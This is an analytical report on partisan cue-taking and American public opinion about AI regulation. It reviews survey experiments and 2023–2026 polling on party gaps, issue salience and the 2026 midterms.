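The cost of complying with different state laws depends on how much they differ. Because HB 286 resembled New York's law, a company could probably have used much of the same safety plan in both states. Some conservatives would have accepted a national standard if it came with protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said that Congress could not block states from protecting people until it had passed its own law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in March 2026 that he hoped for a federal framework that year. Hawley's bill already proposed a single national programme for testing the most advanced models, so Republicans who opposed it could not give a patchwork of state laws as their reason.

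## How party cues change voters' opinions

In 2026 most Republican voters told pollsters that they wanted some regulation of AI, although their party had won an election promising to repeal Biden's rules. Party cues on AI may have had little influence on them, or few of them may have heard any. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily with an experiment than with a poll, because they choose at random who hears a cue and then compare the groups' answers.

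### Following Trump in either direction

Trump has taken both sides of many issues, which makes his statements unusually useful for testing whether voters follow their party or their ideology. Barber and Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), showed survey respondents real statements in which he had supported either a liberal or a conservative policy, and asked for their own opinions. Republicans who cared most about conservative principles would be expected to resist the liberal statements, while those who cared most about their party would adopt whichever position Trump took.

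Many people adopted Trump's position when they were told what it was. Those most likely to do so knew little about politics, identified strongly as Republicans, approved of Trump or called themselves conservatives. Surprisingly, some of these conservatives accepted liberal policies after learning that Trump did. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideology does. However, some people may have trusted Trump's judgment on subjects they knew little about, which would produce the same answers as loyalty.

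In a later experiment, reported in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) tested whether people resist party cues on issues they care about. Before the November 2018 elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the elections, they asked the same people for their opinions on those issues. Each of these questions randomly included a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one, or no mention of him. Support for the liberal policy scored 1, opposition −1 and "don't know" 0. If 10 in every 100 people switched from opposing a policy to supporting it, the average score would rise by 0.2.

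| Republicans' concern about the issue | Trump's position | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Liberal | 0.32 in the liberal direction | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Very much | Liberal | 0.22 in the liberal direction | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Not at all | Conservative | 0.06 in the conservative direction | 0.20 conservative to 0.08 liberal |
| Very much | Conservative | 0.18 in the conservative direction | 0.10 to 0.27 |

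Even Republicans who cared very much about an issue moved towards a liberal policy when Trump supported it, by the equivalent of 11 people in 100 switching sides. Those who cared more were somewhat more resistant to his liberal positions but more responsive to his conservative ones. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so these differences are less certain than the finding that people follow Trump. Only 3 per cent of all ratings of how much people cared were "not at all", so the estimates for people who did not care depend heavily on the trend among those who did.

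Barber and Pope also admit that they cannot separate Trump's personal influence from that of his party label. They had no comparable Democrat to test, because few politicians have contradicted themselves on so many subjects.

### How long a cue lasts

People in a survey answer seconds after reading the cue, but voters may hear a candidate's position weeks before anyone asks them about it. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt questioned people twice about five issues, including foreign aid, a single-payer health system and audits of the Federal Reserve. They told some respondents where Barack Obama and Trump stood on each issue.

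In the first survey, the cue moved opinions towards the respondent's party by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group that saw no cue to its 61st percentile. By the follow-up survey, the effect had fallen by about half, to 0.13. The decline was similar in both parties, although the sample had too few Republicans for a precise estimate.

The remaining effect was probably a real change of opinion. Some respondents saw the cues in the first survey but gave their opinions only in the second, so they had no earlier answers to repeat. As far as the data can show, the cues affected them at least as much as they did the others. But the experiment tested only one exposure, and a candidate who repeats a line at every rally may keep renewing its effect.

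### When donors are behind the position

In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison (2021) tested whether people still follow their party after learning that lobbyists or donors had influenced it. Respondents read a news story about a proposal, with arguments for and against. One version omitted the parties' positions, and a second included the support of the reader's own party. A third added that interest groups had lobbied the party or that companies that stood to gain had given money to its legislators, and quoted an analyst who called this "the cold reality of big-money politics".

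In three experiments with about 5,000 people in total, learning that their party supported a proposal raised people's support for it by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about half as large when the story also mentioned lobbying or donations. The first experiment was about handing air traffic control to a private non-profit agency, and the other two were about state taxes.

Robison compared three theories of why people follow party cues. If they follow out of group loyalty, they should dismiss the lobbying accusation. If they use the party's position as a shortcut for identifying good policy, they should worry less when a friendly group did the lobbying or when the position was typical of the party. If they mainly fear that self-interested leaders are cheating them, they should follow the party less in all these cases. The results fitted the last theory best. Republicans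 followed their party less whether companies or labour unions had lobbied it, even though they trusted companies more than Democrats did. In the third experiment, people who had read the accusation expected the policy to turn out almost as well as people who had not. They apparently objected more to how the party had reached its position than to the policy.

In a fourth experiment, however, the accusation made little difference to the cue's effect. Robison repeated the tax study with about 1,000 people in September 2020, during a presidential campaign. The cue raised support by 12 points without the accusation and by 10 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read the accusation thought worse of the legislators' motives but followed them anyway. Robison suggests that the campaign may have made people more eager to defend their side, and that they may also have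 known more about taxes by then. Across all four experiments combined, the accusation still halved the cue's effect, but the fourth may be a better guide to 2024 because that was also a campaign year.

### What to expect for AI

AI policy looked like an issue on which party cues could change voters' opinions. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, links early bipartisan support for AI policy to a lack of established partisan cues and settled coalitions. During the 2024 campaign, the political scientist Matt Levendusky told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

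A Republican who knew little about AI and heard that Trump opposed Biden's rules should have been easy to persuade. But people who know little about politics are also the least likely to hear about such positions, and the platform gave the repeal promise little prominence. If one in five Republicans heard the promise, and hearing it lowered their support for the rules by 8 points, as in Robison's experiments, average support among Republicans would fall by 1.6 points. If half of that effect faded before a poll was taken, the remaining 0.8 points would be too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

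Voters with settled views may be more open to party cues than one would expect. Deregulation is a conventional conservative position, and in the panel study, Republicans who cared about an issue responded most to conservative cues. But the study covered familiar issues, on which Republicans who care a great deal probably already lean conservative. A Republican parent who cares about AI because a chatbot harmed a child does not start with that leaning. I expect Trump would influence such a parent's opinion of computing thresholds more than their opinion of chatbots for children.

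Cues should also be weaker when a party's politicians disagree. Barber and Pope cite a 2020 study by Agadjanian in which conflicting information from within a party reduced the effect of cues. Republicans who listened to both Trump and Hawley heard conflicting cues, as did Democrats who listened to both Wiener and Pelosi.

Biden's name on the order probably made it harder for Republicans to support. Ma and Miles (2025) told people which parties supported or opposed a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell when people's own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it. In 2024, the Republican Party opposed Biden's order and Democrats supported it. Neither was true of the similar plan from Romney and Moran. Republican voters should therefore be more hostile to "Biden's AI order" than to a description of the same duties without his name. This fits the Ipsos poll of late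 2023, in which Republicans supported many of the order's measures.

Evidence that technology donors had influenced Trump's policy should have weakened the cue for Republicans who knew about it. In Robison's combined results for positions typical of a party, the cue's effect was 9 points without an accusation of donor influence and 6 points with one. Probably few voters knew which investors had dined with Trump, and the fourth experiment suggests that those who did may have excused it during the campaign. These results don't directly apply to Republican attacks on effective altruist money, because Robison tested accusations against people's own party. He expected accusations against the other party to change little, because people already have a reason to reject that party's policies.

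A party cue about AI rules should affect voters' opinions of the rules more than their beliefs about AI's dangers. In Robison's third experiment, learning that their party supported a policy made people only about 4 points more optimistic about its results. Polls so far fit that pattern. Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) found that they perceived nearly the same level of risk in July 2026. Neither survey shows that cues caused the pattern, and Democrats may have turned against the companies because of what the companies did.

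### What researchers have tested on AI

Before the campaign, people already disagreed about AI in ways that could contribute to a partisan dispute. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI, including whether it would raise wages and whether it would help workers or replace them. A statistical method grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers into four types, which Magistro (2026) calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains in *Mapping the Mindsets*. Complementers expect AI to help workers, while Substituters expect it to replace them.

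People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs also matched political preferences, "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". The researchers ran the survey in November 2023, just before Trump first promised to cancel the Biden order, so his campaign against it cannot explain the division. The journal *Public Opinion Quarterly* later accepted the study.

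Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. That is plausible, but they measured beliefs and did not test how people respond when a politician appeals to them. It is also unclear which party would benefit. Magistro reports that Substituters were more likely to favour heavy regulation of AI and taxes on automation, which sound Democratic, but also restrictions on immigration, which sound Republican. Bannon's politics combine several of these positions. The survey was about jobs and prices, so it is weak evidence of whether catastrophic AI risk would divide voters in the same way.

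Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied regulation directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

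People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of who wrote the rules or where they applied. Americans also preferred safety to innovation, and government rules to rules written by firms. People on the economic left and right made similar choices. They differed only modestly in their support for government rules, which the researchers had expected to be stronger on the left. How strongly people preferred safety depended much more on how risky they thought AI was than on their economic views. The preference was about 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these.

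The weak effect of ideology is some evidence that AI safety isn't naturally a left-wing issue. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by opinions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined the answers from all seven countries. A gap between American Republicans and Democrats could disappear in such an average. The proposals also carried no party labels, so the results show what people choose without being told their party's position.

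A search found no experiment that told people a party's position on AI risk and then measured their opinions, although one may exist. The closest was *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which researchers told partisans that Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, then asked about AI regulation and a temporary ban on powerful systems. This design could show whether people excuse their own party's misconduct, but not whether they adopt its policy. The Institute for Family Studies' comparison of Hawley and Andreessen could not isolate the effect of a speaker's name because their statements differed.

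In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) has registered an experiment with 600 to 800 people that runs until November 2026. Participants think about either their economic group or their cultural group before answering questions about AI policy and dividing $100 among four organisations. The experiment does not include party cues either. Researchers could easily design an experiment that does by using Trump's record, since his repeal promise and his later review of advanced models would let them truthfully show Republicans either position.

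## What polls show about the partisan divide, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Polls cannot prove that party cues caused the change, but pollsters have repeated a few questions often enough to show how far each party moved. Whether the parties disagree about regulation depends on the question. In 2025 and 2026 the party gap ranged from 3 points, on testing some AI systems before anyone uses them, to 29 points, on whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI.

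### Repeated questions

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that about half of each party was more concerned than excited in June 2025. The Republican share had fallen 9 points since 2023 and the Democratic share had risen 5.

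Pew has also asked twice about confidence in the government and in AI companies, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the results by party. Two university pollsters have repeated questions since Trump returned to office. Quinnipiac University repeated questions from *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in a 2026 poll with the same title. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and in summer for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

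| Answer | Source | Surveys | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | 2023 and 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% | R +13 to D +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 2024 and 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | R +16 to D +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 2024 and 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | R +1 to D +12 |
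| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | April 2025 and March 2026 | 46% to 52% | 50% to 59% | D +4 to D +7 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Spring and summer 2026 | 53% to 58% | 77% to 80% | D +24 to D +22 |
| Oppose new data centres in my area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Spring and summer 2026 | 39% to 54% | 57% to 69% | D +18 to D +15 |

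R +13 means that the share of Republicans who gave the answer was 13 points higher than the share of Democrats. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party with that party, while Quinnipiac reports independents separately. This makes Quinnipiac's Republicans and Democrats more committed on average, which probably widens its gaps a little.

Between the Biden years and Trump's second term, Pew found that Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. On questions first asked after Trump's return, both parties became more critical over time. Some of these later changes may be due to chance, since Annenberg interviewed only about 500 Republicans each time, but opposition to data centres clearly rose in both parties. The parties seem to have diverged around the change of president and then both grown warier, although no pollster asked the same question often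 enough to track opinion over the whole period.

Among Republicans in Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 6 points. The share who expected more good than harm also rose, from 36 to 39 per cent, because the undecided share fell by half.

Pew's question about AI in daily life shows Republicans, whose leaders were attacking AI rules, becoming less concerned between 2023 and 2025 while Democrats became more concerned. Because Republicans had started out more worried, these shifts almost eliminated the gap between the parties. The smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the issue was becoming less partisan.

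Republicans were also worried about AI before the campaign. Tech Brew (2025) reported that they had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mostly concerned in both 2021 and 2023. It is unclear how much of their later change happened before the 2024 election, because Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists national results for every year but no party figures for 2024 or 2026.

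### Why the national figure barely moved

Nationally, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026. These steady totals do not mean that the campaign and its aftermath had no effect on public opinion.

Each party affects the national figure in proportion to its size. In the survey that Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, describe, Republicans and those who lean Republican were 45 per cent of the weighted sample, and Democrats and those who lean Democratic were 49 per cent. If the shares were about the same in 2023 and 2025, the parties' contributions were:

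- Republicans: 0.45 × (50 − 59) = −4.05 points
- Democrats: 0.49 × (51 − 46) = +2.45 points

Together they lower the national figure by 1.6 points, but Pew reported a fall of 2. The difference could be due to rounding or to the 6 per cent of people who lean to neither party.

The parties' shifts cancelled out even more closely on confidence in AI companies. Republican distrust fell by 7 points and Democratic distrust rose by 6, which implies a national change of −0.2 points. Pew found national distrust at 59 per cent in both years.

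Sampling error cannot explain the reversal. Pew's margins of error in February 2026 were 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, which combine to about 3.2 points for the difference between them. A 13-point gap is far outside that margin, though a 1-point gap like the one in 2025 falls within it.

The Republican figure could also have fallen because technology enthusiasts moved to Trump, without anyone becoming less worried. This probably happened on a small scale, but it would take an implausible number of newcomers to produce the whole change. If only 30 per cent of newcomers were mostly concerned about AI, and the share among other Republicans stayed at 59 per cent, newcomers would have to be nearly a third of all Republicans to bring the average down to 50.

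Age may also explain a small part of the change. Axios has suggested that the parties' views of AI diverged partly because young people, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI rose by 5 points among adults under 30, but fell by 7 among those aged 50 to 64 and by 5 among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). If the share of people under 30 were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share over 50 were 10 points lower, these trends would move the parties apart by only about 1 point. The parties moved apart by 14 points in Pew's surveys, so most of the change must have happened among people of the same age.

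### Who holds the White House

The largest reversal in the table is in confidence in the government. Pew asked about "the U.S. government", which meant the Biden administration in 2024 and the Trump administration in 2026. People generally trust the government more when their own party runs it, and many respondents may therefore have been rating the president rather than any AI policy.

The timing supports this explanation. In March 2025, about ten weeks after Trump's inauguration, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, but he would not release his AI Action Plan for another four months, and most of his disputes with the states had not begun. Democrats had not lost faith in regulation itself, since 54 per cent of them trusted the European Union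 to do it, compared with a third of Republicans.

Polls in 2026 found that the president's closest supporters had the most confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. In a January Fox News (2026) poll, 57 per cent of people who supported Trump's MAGA movement were confident, while 63 per cent of all voters had little faith. Fox's national figure had again hardly changed, from 39 per cent confident in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented this as growing doubt, but the 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so there may have been no change.

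Democrats also had reasons to change their minds that did not depend on party loyalty. Someone who valued the Biden order could reasonably have less confidence in a government that had cancelled it. Democratic distrust rose by 20 points while Republican distrust fell by 9, and if party loyalty were the only cause, the two changes might be closer in size. Republicans may somewhat distrust any federal regulator, even one run by their own party. Pollsters could test these explanations by repeating the question under a Democratic president, but not before 2029.

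Annenberg's question about the amount of regulation has the same ambiguity. The 24-point gap between the parties in spring 2026 arose because 38 per cent of Republicans, but only 13 per cent of Democrats, thought the government had done about the right amount. Few in either party said it had done too much (7 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats), so the gap was not a disagreement between people who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less.

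Republicans who were content with the amount of regulation may just have been expressing approval of Trump's government. Some may have favoured deregulation and been satisfied because Trump had already acted on it. Either way, few Republicans wanted him to cut regulation further, and the share who thought the amount was about right had fallen to 31 per cent by summer.

Party gaps are much larger when the question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. AI divided the parties least of the policy areas, and 24 per cent of people thought Harris would have done about as well as Trump on it, compared with 7 per cent on immigration. The article's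 claim that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing" is wrong, because the gap was 24 points even when Annenberg asked only about the policy.

### Rules that both parties support

Gallup found much more agreement in 2025 when it asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent of all adults preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Many who favoured rules also cared about foreign competition, since 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank concerned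 with American technological strength.

In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about specific AI rules. Eighty-four per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats wanted all new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in banking or health care, to pass a government-run test before use. Eighty-two per cent of Republicans and 78 per cent of Democrats supported government audits of such programs already in use. Republicans were at least as favourable as Democrats to every domestic rule described in the survey report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

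The tests in this proposal would look for "biased decisions" as well as security flaws. Although the Republican platform had attacked Biden's order as left-wing, a large majority of Republicans accepted this stricter policy when a pollster described it without his name. They may have been thinking of bias against people like themselves. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican voters objected to testing AI for discrimination.

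In May 2026, 16 months into Trump's second term, another Fox News (2026) poll asked voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, and 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose the public interest.

### Where the gap widens

The parties disagree more when a question involves other countries. In the same Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). These gaps may have little to do with AI, since the parties have disagreed about international cooperation on many subjects, but they help explain why opponents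 of regulation talk so much about China.

Polls conflict on how far the parties differ over the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found in the autumn of 2026 that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reported. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The national totals were almost identical, at 64 and 65 per cent.

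The answer choices probably do not explain the difference. More people in YouGov's poll gave no clear opinion, but only about 6 per cent of its Republicans did so, too few to turn a 5-point gap into one of more than 20. Differences in how the two organisations recruit respondents may matter. It may also matter that, between the two polls, leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown and Trump publicly opposed one. Republicans who thought in June that AI was moving too fast could have heard the president take the other side by September. A party cue would be expected to work this way, but two polls by different organisations are weak evidence for it.

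Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The difference also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but for Anthropic it was only 1 point. The scores do not measure the percentage of people who approve of a company.

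Axios pointed out that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Republicans did not warm to Anthropic as they did to OpenAI, which would be surprising if they had just come to like AI in general. The difference suggests that some people judge AI companies by how well they get on with Trump. Many respondents may also have known too little about Anthropic to have a partisan opinion of it.

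### A 12-point gap and no effect of party

Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked in April 2025 whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Sixty-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreed. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless concluded that the parties were "of one mind". They reported that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

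Ideology is the difficult item in that list, because it overlaps so much with party. Suppose that 70 per cent of liberals and 50 per cent of conservatives want strict regulation, whichever party they belong to. If four in five Democrats are liberal and four in five Republicans are conservative, the parties' averages are:

- Democrats: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent
- Republicans: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 per cent

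These match the averages in the poll. In this invented case, a liberal Republican and a liberal Democrat are equally likely to want strict regulation, so a statistical model that controls for ideology would show no effect of party. But a member of Congress would still face a 12-point gap between Republican and Democratic voters.

If Republicans had been taking their cue from Trump on AI regardless of their own principles, party should have mattered even among people with the same ideology. Eichen and colleagues found no clear sign of that in early 2025. However, a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect, and party and ideology overlap so much that their separate effects are hard to estimate. Party leaders can also influence what people think being conservative requires, in which case controlling for ideology would remove part of the effect of party cues.

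Eichen and colleagues had better evidence for their claim that majorities of both parties supported strict regulation. But the parties can still differ widely when majorities of both hold the same view. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 88 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

### Wording, knowledge and sponsors

The same poll can accurately be reported as showing bipartisan worry about AI or a partisan divide, depending on which answers are counted. Quinnipiac found in 2026 that 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 per cent and narrows the gap to 11 points.

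The answer choices matter just as much. A Fox News (2026) poll in April asked which party would handle AI better, and 84 per cent of Republicans chose their own. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted both parties equally or neither, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats chose their own. Roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. Many people in the Fox poll seem to have picked their party only because they had to pick one, which made AI look like any other partisan issue.

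Some of the agreement on safety rules also depends on wording. Gallup asked about AI safety together with data security, which is popular by itself. The question was about "maintaining" rules, which implies that they already exist and that the alternative is to give something up. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so a Republican thinking of stolen bank details and a Democrat thinking of biased hiring software could both say yes.

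The Maryland researchers gave people much more information. Respondents read a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal that experts on both sides had reviewed. The questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) covered AI's benefits as well as fears that bad actors could use it to take down energy grids, and described some of these concerns as "long term or hypothetical". This method is a fair way to find out what people might think after an hour's serious attention, but a poor guide to what they think now or would think after a campaign in which each party presented only its own side. The researchers also recruited their sample from opt-in panels, whose members may be more interested in surveys and technology than the average voter.

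Many Americans say they do not know much about AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 22 per cent of Republicans and 16 per cent of Democrats said they knew hardly anything about it. Asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 56 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats said they did not know enough to say. Opinions based on so little knowledge might be close to guesses, which would make them easier for party leaders to change.

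Annenberg's repeated interviews suggest that people's answers about AI's overall effect are real opinions rather than guesses. Most people who had a view of AI in spring had a similar one in summer. The correlation between each person's spring and summer expectations of AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 would mean that it predicted nothing. The correlation for how often people used AI, a factual question, was only slightly higher at 0.66. The comparison leaves out people who were unsure in either survey, so it makes opinion look somewhat firmer than it is.

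Polls by advocacy groups need more caution because the groups can choose the questions most likely to help their cause and decide afterwards which results to publicise. The question in which Americans for Responsible Innovation made Republicans choose between Bessent and Sacks is an extreme example. Groups that oppose regulation could get the opposite result by asking whether Washington bureaucrats should slow American companies down while China races ahead. Tech Brew listed research from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, beside the Maryland and Massachusetts polls as evidence that the parties agree.

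A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, and one can often check it against a poll from someone with less at stake. In the same advocacy group's poll, 71 per cent of Republicans wanted mandatory independent tests. In Gallup's, 72 per cent of all adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. The questions and samples differ, so the similarity of the two figures is partly luck, but Gallup's result shows that the advocates did not invent the demand for outside testing.

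Pollsters have asked much less about catastrophic AI risk than about AI in general. Maryland's proposals on testing concerned loans, medical care and jobs, and Fox's question about the public interest was broad enough to cover almost any concern. In early 2025, Eichen and colleagues did ask whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said it would. That 7-point gap was smaller than the gap on strict regulation in the same poll.

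## Whether AI mattered less to voters

Most of the polls described so far measured what people thought about AI, not how much it mattered to them. If partisan conflict made voters care less about AI, their attention to it should have fallen only after the Republicans adopted their platform in July 2024. It should also have fallen further among Republicans, whose party had told them that Biden's AI policy was left-wing.

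### Problems that voters named themselves

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. It offers no list, so the answers show what people already have on their minds. Gallup has no separate category for AI, but it counts answers about the "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) gives monthly results from December 2023 to June 2024, and Gallup (2026) gives them from January to July 2026. The table shows a selection of these results.

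| Share naming each problem | Dec 2023 | Mar 2024 | Jun 2024 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and technology | Under 0.5% | 1% | None | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Environment, including climate change | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Cost of living and inflation | 12% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Immigration | 16% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 12% |

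The share of respondents who named technology never rose above 1 per cent in either period. In June 2024, the last month before the platform, Gallup recorded no such answer among the 1,005 adults it surveyed.

By this measure, attention to AI was already so low by July 2024 that it could not fall further. Trump's earlier pledge probably did not cause the low attention either. Gallup began its December 2023 interviews on the 1st, the day before he made the pledge in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and one passage in a speech can hardly have made the country forget about AI within three weeks. If many voters had cared about AI in May 2023, when Altman testified to the Senate, they must have lost interest before Republican leaders took a side.

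Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July 2026, and no more than about six gave a technology answer, too few to compare Republicans with Democrats. The same survey found a clear party difference on immigration, which 24 per cent of Republicans and 5 per cent of Democrats named.

The question is also a poor measure of small issues. Only 2 per cent named the environment in the first half of 2024, although climate change had divided the parties for more than a decade and Congress had recently passed its largest climate law. An issue can matter to parties, donors and some voters even when almost nobody calls it the country's biggest problem. Some worry about AI may also have been counted under other answers. A person afraid of losing a job to AI might have answered "unemployment", but no more than 3 per cent gave that answer in any of these months.

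Polls that offer a list of issues can measure smaller ones, but only if they are on the list. In February 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked voters in competitive House districts what Congress should make a top priority. The list included gun violence, abortion and foreign affairs, but apparently not AI. Counts of news stories or web searches might detect changes too small for Gallup to pick up, but they would also rise whenever a new chatbot came out, and they seldom show which party a reader supports.

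The nominees gave voters little reason to think about AI. Harris and Trump had both spoken of its dangers before the summer of 2024, but in their convention speeches they mentioned it only in passing, as something America should lead in. Because both shifted their emphasis from danger to competition, it seems more likely that the two campaigns were avoiding an unrewarding subject than that one party had abandoned it, though a few remarks are weak evidence.

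### Explanations that do not involve party

Voters may have ignored AI because they were more concerned about the economy and immigration. This is a good explanation of why so few people named technology throughout the period, since more than a third of Americans named an economic problem in June 2024 and a fifth named the government itself. Immigration offers a rough test, because the share of people naming it rose from 16 per cent in December 2023 to 28 per cent in February and March 2024, and was 27 per cent in April. If concern about immigration had displaced concern about AI, technology answers should have been rarest when immigration peaked, but they reached 1 per cent in March and April. The difference is too small to mean much, and Gallup accepts more than one answer, so people could have named both.

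Voters may also have lost interest in AI as the novelty wore off. If so, interest would have peaked soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and faded during 2023. Or people may have relaxed once Biden had signed his order and the companies had promised to test their models. In that case, interest should have fallen from about November 2023, probably more among Democrats, who trusted Biden. Gallup's December figure fits both explanations, but it also fits a simpler one, that most voters had never cared enough about AI to name it.

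The figures cannot distinguish between these three explanations, but they make it very unlikely that the Republican platform caused a large fall in voters' attention to AI. A small fall among the minority who followed AI policy closely would not have shown up in the figures.

### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the parties differed more about AI on several measures than they had in 2024. AI still drew attention in that November's congressional elections, which counts against the idea that partisan conflict lowers attention to it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the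 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races.

A majority in an exit poll and 1 per cent or less in Gallup's surveys can both be accurate. Suppose that 70 out of 100 voters think prices are the country's worst problem, the other 30 think immigration is, and 55 of the 100 also strongly object to a data centre planned nearby. Nobody would name technology in Gallup's survey, but a majority could call data centres a major factor in an exit poll that mentioned them. Gallup's question is better for ranking issues, while the exit poll is better for finding out whether an issue had entered the campaign at all. Without the same question from 2024, however, the exit poll cannot show that attention had risen.

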